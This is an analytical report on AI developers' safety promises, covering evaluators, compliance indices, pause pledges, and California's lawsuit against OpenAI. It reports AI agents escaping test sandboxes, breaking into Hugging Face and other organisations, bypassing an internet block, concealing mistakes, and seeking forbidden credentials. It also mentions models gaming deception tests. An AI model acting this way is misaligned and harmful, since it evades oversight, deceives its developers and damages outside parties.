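The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that the industry set up in 2023 and still supports. Its director, Meserole (2026), named six member firms when he testified to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides into three categories:

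- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards);
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal or tamper with models;
- capabilities of concern, such as a new ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The first two categories are the easiest to share. A company that passes on a jailbreak helps its rivals protect their customers and reveals little about its own progress. A warning about a dangerous capability is harder to share because it may also reveal to competitors how advanced an unreleased model is. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge can make close rivals less careful.

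The agreement has large gaps. Sharing is voluntary, and Meserole did not name xAI or any Chinese developer among the members, so a warning sent through the Forum might not reach them. The categories do not clearly cover accidents, such as an agent breaking out of a test network, although the lessons from one might count as information about autonomy. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see how anyone would enforce it. The same contributor thought private channels could also help, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let it show other developers worrying research that they would never let it publish.

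Developers can also brief officials informally about a new capability or an early result from internal testing. Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that companies need clearer legal protections before they will share more. The request is self-interested, but a company that reports a danger early does create a record that a regulator or plaintiff could later use against it. It would have avoided that risk by never looking for the danger.

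### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers to set the scope of its information-sharing agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which sharing warnings seldom does. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

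Rival developers take a much greater legal risk when they agree on when to train or release a model than when they share safety information. Suppose company A discovers that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen. A can send company B the questions that exposed the danger, so that B can test its own model. A can also delay its release and explain why, and B can decide on its own to do the same. But if A and B agree that neither will release a model until both have a working safeguard, they have jointly restricted what customers can buy, and someone could sue them.

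Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who claimed that racing was too dangerous would be making a similar argument. They might do better with an agreement on common tests, which leaves each company free to decide when to release.

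The government can reduce the antitrust risk but not easily remove it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and some already have over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Crowell & Moring thinks the regular meetings on standards under the White House Accord may also raise antitrust concerns. Amodei wants a waiver because of these remaining risks.

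The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would benefit established companies such as Anthropic at the expense of newcomers, who could not afford to comply with the rules. This objection is strongest against a broad permission to coordinate, since companies allowed to discuss the pace of development could easily end up discussing prices and products. It is weaker against a waiver limited to named dangers, if officials attend the meetings and the text of any agreement is published.

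### Evaluators inside the company

A developer that slows down on its own still has to convince others that it has done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

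An evaluator who receives only a finished model can miss problems that were visible during training. For example, a model might pass a deception test because training rewarded it for recognising that test. An evaluator with access to the training records and the engineers would be much more likely to discover this.

Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators employee-level access when Dario Amodei published his essay. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised his company would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but outlined no policy of his own.

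On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to OpenAI's agreement with Apollo. It draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

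| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, as the assessment requires |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever falls outside the agreed selection |
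| Publication | No approval needed for findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, including questions that Apollo could not assess |
| Company's control | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; limits on using what staff say |

Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For similar reasons, METR's team cannot share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. These barriers allow one organisation to work inside several rival companies, which matters because few organisations can do these evaluations.

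Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, the consulting firm, is still at an early stage and has more limited access. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

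OpenAI's agreements are more like a set of defined projects. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz likens to contract work.

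Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of carrying out the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The difference in access matters because an employee who notices something odd in one project can look for it in the next, while an assessor who sees only selected material has to ask for more, and the company can refuse.

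The rule on conversations with staff is also restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a monitoring system for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If the logs are outside the agreed material and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule does protect OpenAI from false rumours, and readers would at least know that something was missing.

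### What confidentiality protects, and what it costs

Companies let outsiders see far more in private than they publish. Anthropic justified this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on much the same grounds that SB 53 allows for redactions, and counted details of training and computing power among its commercial secrets. Full publication would therefore be a poor standard for judging these agreements.

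When outside testers see evidence in confidence, the public has to trust them. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, including internal test results and a survey of how its staff used its models. METR tried to mark each place where such evidence had informed its conclusions, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. Readers could see METR's judgement and part of its reasoning, but could not repeat the assessment.

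Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them and publish the outcome. The claims have to be more specific than "Our models are safe." For example, an evaluator with the records could confirm or reject the claim that "No model tried to disable its monitoring during internal use between March and June" without publishing the records. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would know what it had checked.

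That trust is harder to justify if the evaluator needs the company's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters, as cited by NDTV. Anthropic softened its position during the talks. An evaluator that angers one developer may lose its access there, and other developers may be reluctant to let it in.

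Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but critics question its independence too. The American Conservative reports that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Although this connection does not show that METR's findings are biased, it makes public evidence more valuable, because readers who doubt the evaluator could judge that evidence for themselves.

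Outside evaluators also need employees to feel able to speak to them frankly. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, but if engineers think a frank answer could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, however much access their contract gives them.

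Amodei's comparison with banks shows which powers evaluators at AI companies lack. A bank cannot choose its supervisor or end the supervision, and the supervisor can order changes. Even those powers are sometimes not enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, and its depositors did not know about them because such warnings are confidential. Evaluators have less power than bank supervisors, so publication is their main way to put pressure on a company that ignores them.

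In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His plan would also let the government block models that independent tests had found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A law could stop a developer from ending an evaluation because it disliked the results. The law would also need to specify who selects and pays the evaluators, because a company that could replace them every year would keep much of its present influence over what they publish.

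## Have developers kept their promises?

Evaluators began working inside developers only in October 2026, so most of what outsiders know about earlier promises comes from documents the developers chose to publish. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework it promised, and can compare versions to see whether the company later weakened it. Checking whether the company followed the framework is much harder, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

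A developer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it publishes a framework on time and promises in it to stop training if a model could help a novice make a pathogen. A year later it changes "will stop" to "will consider stopping", then finds that a model it is training has this ability and continues anyway. The developer has published what it promised to publish and broken no rule in force at the time, but others have lost the protection they were counting on.

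### What the White House signatories could show

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed study of the 2023 White House commitments. They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using evidence the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports and policies, used an AI search tool to find more, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

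The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 reported what their main model could do, which helps to sell it, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger the commitments listed, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

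Some high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their promises. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and received most of these points automatically.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but its detailed results give 23%, with 10 at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed table but is listed at zero in the introduction. On either count, most signatories had published nothing to show that they were protecting their weights from theft.

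The study measures disclosure more directly than conduct, because Wang and colleagues scored an indicator zero whenever they found no public evidence for it. A company that kept its weights on isolated machines without saying so would score zero, while one that published an excellent security policy and ignored it would score full marks. The researchers also gave credit for a relevant step even if a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

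Wang and colleagues' scores cannot show what the companies would have done without the promise. That would require scores from before July 2023 or a comparison with similar companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, and members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Signing early may have encouraged better practice, but companies that already had large safety teams may have been more willing to sign early. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because the July and September signatories both had more than 15 months to publish evidence.

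### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because they named a document and a deadline, the French summit of February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each signatory has published. In December 2025, the list stood as follows:

| Status | Organisations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 12 |
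| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) | 2 |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

Ten of the 16 original signatories and two of the four that joined later had published a framework. An earlier version of METR's list had 11 frameworks, with Nvidia's still missing and xAI's only a draft, so the count rose by just one during most of 2025.

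The number of signatories with published frameworks has probably changed little since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, checked seven of the signatories in June 2026. Five had published frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not. The total therefore remains 12 of 20 unless one of the other signatories published a framework during 2026. Mistral may have written one without publishing it, because it signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers of the riskiest models send their frameworks to the AI Office. An unpublished framework would satisfy the regulator but would not fulfil the promise made at Seoul to publish one.

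Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test. It judged that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every component of the promise. METR's list of 12 includes both companies because METR records whether a document exists, and it says that listing one is not an endorsement. A listed framework may lack a usable threshold or any account of who decides to stop.

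In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that thresholds were rarely numerical and that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision. The institute recorded the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented", and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's status came from its own answer to a survey, and a company that reports unfinished work may just be more candid than one that reports its work as nearly complete.

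### What the newer indices measure

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in their areas of expertise, guided by 37 indicators in six domains. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six results.

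Anthropic scored highest with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The next table shows the scores of seven companies alongside the other evidence. Its column on pausing gives the reviewers' view of what each company still promises in its framework.

| Company | White House promises (evidence to 2024) | Seoul framework | Promise to pause, mid-2026 | AI Safety Index score, 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
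|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | Depends on competitors | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | Adjustable if competitors are less careful | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | Effectively void | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | Published | Weakened | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | No framework | 0.88 |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | No procedure for acting on thresholds | 0.65 |
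| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | No framework | 0.33 |

The overall score is a poor guide to worst-case outcomes because it weights all six domains equally. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for "existential safety", the domain that covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. No company scored higher than D+ in that domain. A developer could raise its overall score by publishing the standing instructions it gives its chatbot without being any better prepared for a loss of control.

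Two of the findings concern the companies' conduct more directly. None of the companies had run controlled trials of how much its current flagship model increased people's ability to cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside tests took place relative to internal use, and it said the tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The companies had promised at Seoul to assess risks before deployment, but the text does not make clear whether internal use counts as deployment.

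The institute admits that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D. Some indicators partly measure cooperation with the institute's work. One records whether a company answered its survey, and another whether the company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. xAI skipped the survey this time and fell from fourth place to seventh, but the published grades do not show how much of the fall came from worse practice rather than missing answers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

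The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only what companies disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on society. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this edition as the latest and urged caution about the fall because the criteria had changed.

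Caution is justified in comparing the 2024 and 2025 scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy, added companies that had never taken part, and gathered the evidence themselves for six companies. In 2024, every company had submitted its own report. The differences between companies scored in both years are more informative than the average. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter criteria can hardly explain why Meta lost nearly six times as many points as Anthropic. Companies also withdrew some information. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

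A company can score very well on this index and still have published little about catastrophic risk. IBM has the highest score in the index's history, yet METR does not count it among the companies that have published a framework for severe risks. xAI has published such a framework but shares last place. The index also does not independently confirm the White House study. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both, and Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on an earlier edition of the index.

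### Promises with and without a date

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In 2023 it had promised the White House a report, including safety test results, for every major release, and it had reaffirmed that practice at Seoul. In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

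Google replied that it was keeping its promises. It had described the March version as experimental, said it had already tested the model, and planned to publish the model card when the model became generally available. That happened in June, so by Google's reckoning the documents were early. But within days of the March release, anyone with a free account could use the model, and the "experimental" label did not limit what they could do with it.

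The delay mattered because the documents showed that the model had reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, a warning level set below the capability threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the alert led to more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Google seems to have done what its framework required, but the public had been using the model for weeks before it learned of the warning.

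Neither promise set a deadline for reports after a release or specified whether experimental releases counted. A promise OpenAI made to California's attorney general in October 2025 was much more exact. The agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure gave it one year to add a director to its nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

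*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, concedes that the appointment met the minimum requirement but argues that it missed the intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards and are supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' returns. Because the promise was exact, OpenAI could not plausibly claim to have kept it without making the appointment, but it also had no duty to do more. The attorney general also had legal powers over the restructuring, whereas the White House and the Seoul hosts had asked for voluntary promises.

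### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first framework of its kind. Anthropic promised in it to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe what is left as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what rivals do.

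Anthropic in effect gave up a promise to pause and offered more disclosure instead. It argued that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe. Less careful rivals would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular reports on the risks of the company's models, outside review of some of those reports, and a published roadmap of safety goals.

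A company might find that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and expect to need three months to build a safeguard. The old policy would require it to stop training more powerful models until the safeguard was ready. The new one would require it to weigh a pause only if its nearest rival was well behind. If the rival was three weeks behind, the company could continue training and explain the risk in a report.

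Anthropic's argument has some force. A pause by one company would do little good if a less careful rival built the same model a month later, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody. But the exception applies when rivals are close, which is when the danger is greatest in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a developer with a large lead is careful anyway, so a promise to pause only from a comfortable lead mainly restrains the company when competition already leaves it room to be careful.

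Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". When each company's restraint depends on its rivals', none may stop even if all are willing to. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down. The head of Google DeepMind also said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, these statements were conditional on many companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the statements defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

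Some revisions have expanded developers' policies. Google DeepMind's updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models more fully, and Meta has added provisions on loss of control. But frequent changes make it harder to judge whether developers have kept to their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026, so anyone who accuses Anthropic of breaking its policy first has to establish which version applied at the time of the alleged breach.

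### The pauses of 2026

Within weeks of the institute's report, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without waiting for their rivals to do the same:

- On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of its framework for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls.
- On 18 August, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run of such training until 28 August.
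- On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as access to a computer or the internet.
- On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

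By pausing training, OpenAI delayed work on its most valuable products while its competitors were free to continue, which the clauses about competitors were written to avoid. The pauses are some evidence that a company in a race can stop, at least for a few weeks. But embedded evaluators had not yet started work, so the public knows about the pauses mainly from the companies' own announcements.

All but the last of them also came soon after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. OpenAI linked its September pause to an agent that got around a block on internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

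### Did the pauses keep a promise?

A pause keeps a promise if the company had said in advance what would make it stop, and that then happened. OpenAI's decision of 7 August fits this description best. Its framework required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, but did not require the company to abandon the model. OpenAI applied tighter controls before it was certain that Astra had reached that level. It had shown the same caution with ChatGPT agent in 2025. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began a limited release with the most dangerous hacking abilities restricted. Even in this case, the motive for the decision is uncertain, because the Hugging Face attack had happened less than a month before.

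The later training pauses look more like responses to incidents than kept promises. OpenAI's thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended systems. They did not require training to stop if agents escaped from a test. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that it also found the existing ones inadequate. Anthropic had withdrawn its old promise to pause six months earlier, so it held back when that promise no longer required it to.

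It is harder to tell whether OpenAI was keeping a promise when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. No published account ties the decision to a particular threshold, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason, since customers would not want an agent that sent emails or deleted files without permission. Still, the company reportedly acted on its own test results before the public could use the model, which is closer to what the signatories promised at Seoul than a pause that begins after a break-in. The decision would be stronger evidence of a kept promise if OpenAI published the test, the score it required and the score the model got.

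Disclosure improved under the same pressure. In its survey answers for the 2026 index, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. In September, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, it voluntarily disclosed six incidents from the previous six months and introduced a system for tracking and reporting others. Models had concealed mistakes, sought credentials they were not allowed to have, uploaded files to the public internet and communicated between environments that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. The public heard about some of these incidents months late, but no law clearly required OpenAI to report them.

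The difference between keeping a promise and reacting to an accident matters most when the harm cannot be undone. The July break-ins did limited damage, and the companies had time to stop and repair their controls. A company that waits for a similar warning before it pauses is relying on the first serious failure being small. Rivals and governments also cannot plan around a pause that nobody has promised. If OpenAI had stated in 2025 that it would stop training for at least two weeks after any break-in by its agents, Anthropic and Google could have made matching promises. In July they would have known to expect a pause and could have checked whether it happened.

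## What happens when a developer breaks a promise or a rule?

A promise to pause reassures rivals and governments only if the developer expects to lose something by breaking it. Voluntary commitments carry no penalty of their own, and the first American law on frontier models, California's SB 53, took effect only in January 2026. But older laws on deceptive business practices and public nuisance apply to AI developers, and California is now using both against OpenAI.

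### The routes of enforcement

| Route | What the enforcer must show | Who can act | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law, such as SB 53 | The developer broke its framework, failed to report an incident or misled people about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Consumer-protection law | Statements were likely to mislead, or business practices were unlawful or unfair | Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, some private plaintiffs | Court orders, repayment, loss of profits, sometimes fines |
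| Public nuisance | Conduct harmfully affects a considerable number of people | Mainly public officials | Order to remove the danger or pay for its removal |
| EU AI Act | The provider broke its duties or withheld information | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or recall of a model |
| Reputation | Nothing | Customers, investors, staff | Lost sales, investment or employees |

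Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary promise some legal force. A developer may have no duty to monitor its test models around the clock, but an attorney general can sue if the developer falsely tells customers that it does so. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. The law is much less useful when a company openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, because the public then knows the promise no longer holds. Consumer-protection law also gives companies a reason to be vague, as do SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework.

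Customers can punish a company without going to court, but there is little sign that they have punished OpenAI. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The second figure is uncertain and may not measure quite the same thing as the first, but neither is a sign that customers were leaving. Most of them had lost nothing in the attack, which hit another company.

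### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a framework

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the first prominent accusation that one had not done so came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged the model was released without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required.

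The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to the Midas Project, the framework requires them for any model with High cyber risk. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex says they are needed only when that risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed the model lacked. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI broke its framework and therefore the law, but on OpenAI's reading it complied with both if it judged the model's autonomy correctly.

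OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the safety report had clarified what it meant. To assess autonomy, OpenAI had relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

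The objection about timing is persuasive whichever reading is correct. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so OpenAI could have amended the sentence first. If a developer can instead interpret its framework in the document that announces a model, it can decide what a rule means just when the rule becomes inconvenient. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract clause against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks.

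In 2025, OpenAI treated doubt about ChatGPT agent as a reason to add safeguards. It later withheld safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not demonstrated autonomy, although OpenAI's tests could not determine whether the model was capable of it.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether it had examined the complaint and rejected it or had never opened a case. In the autumn, the office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

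### When each party knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The sequence was as follows:

- 11 to 13 July: the agents carried out the attack.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed that it had been the target of an attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.
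- 21 July: OpenAI announced the incident, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
- 26 August: OpenAI published a detailed report, and METR and Redwood Research published independent ones.

OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to identify its agents, then went public about a day later. It says it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. California alleges that, over several weeks, OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

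The deadlines in the frontier AI laws would not have helped with this delay. They start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can discover incidents late, or never, without missing a deadline.

### What California alleges against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions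 and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the civil code on public nuisance, not SB 53. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 could still support that claim. But the state requests $2,500 penalties, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

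The older Unfair Competition Law may simply be easier to use than SB 53. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and its ban on misleading statements mainly concerns catastrophic risk. The state would therefore have to connect the Hugging Face attack, which did limited damage, to a far greater danger. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI misdescribed its tests, regardless of how much damage they did.

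The complaint calls several assurances misleading. OpenAI had allegedly told the public that:

- it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight;
- it had appropriate safeguards in place throughout development;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests models, were secure enough to prevent real-world damage.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models during experiments, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak. The allegation about monitoring has some support, because OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

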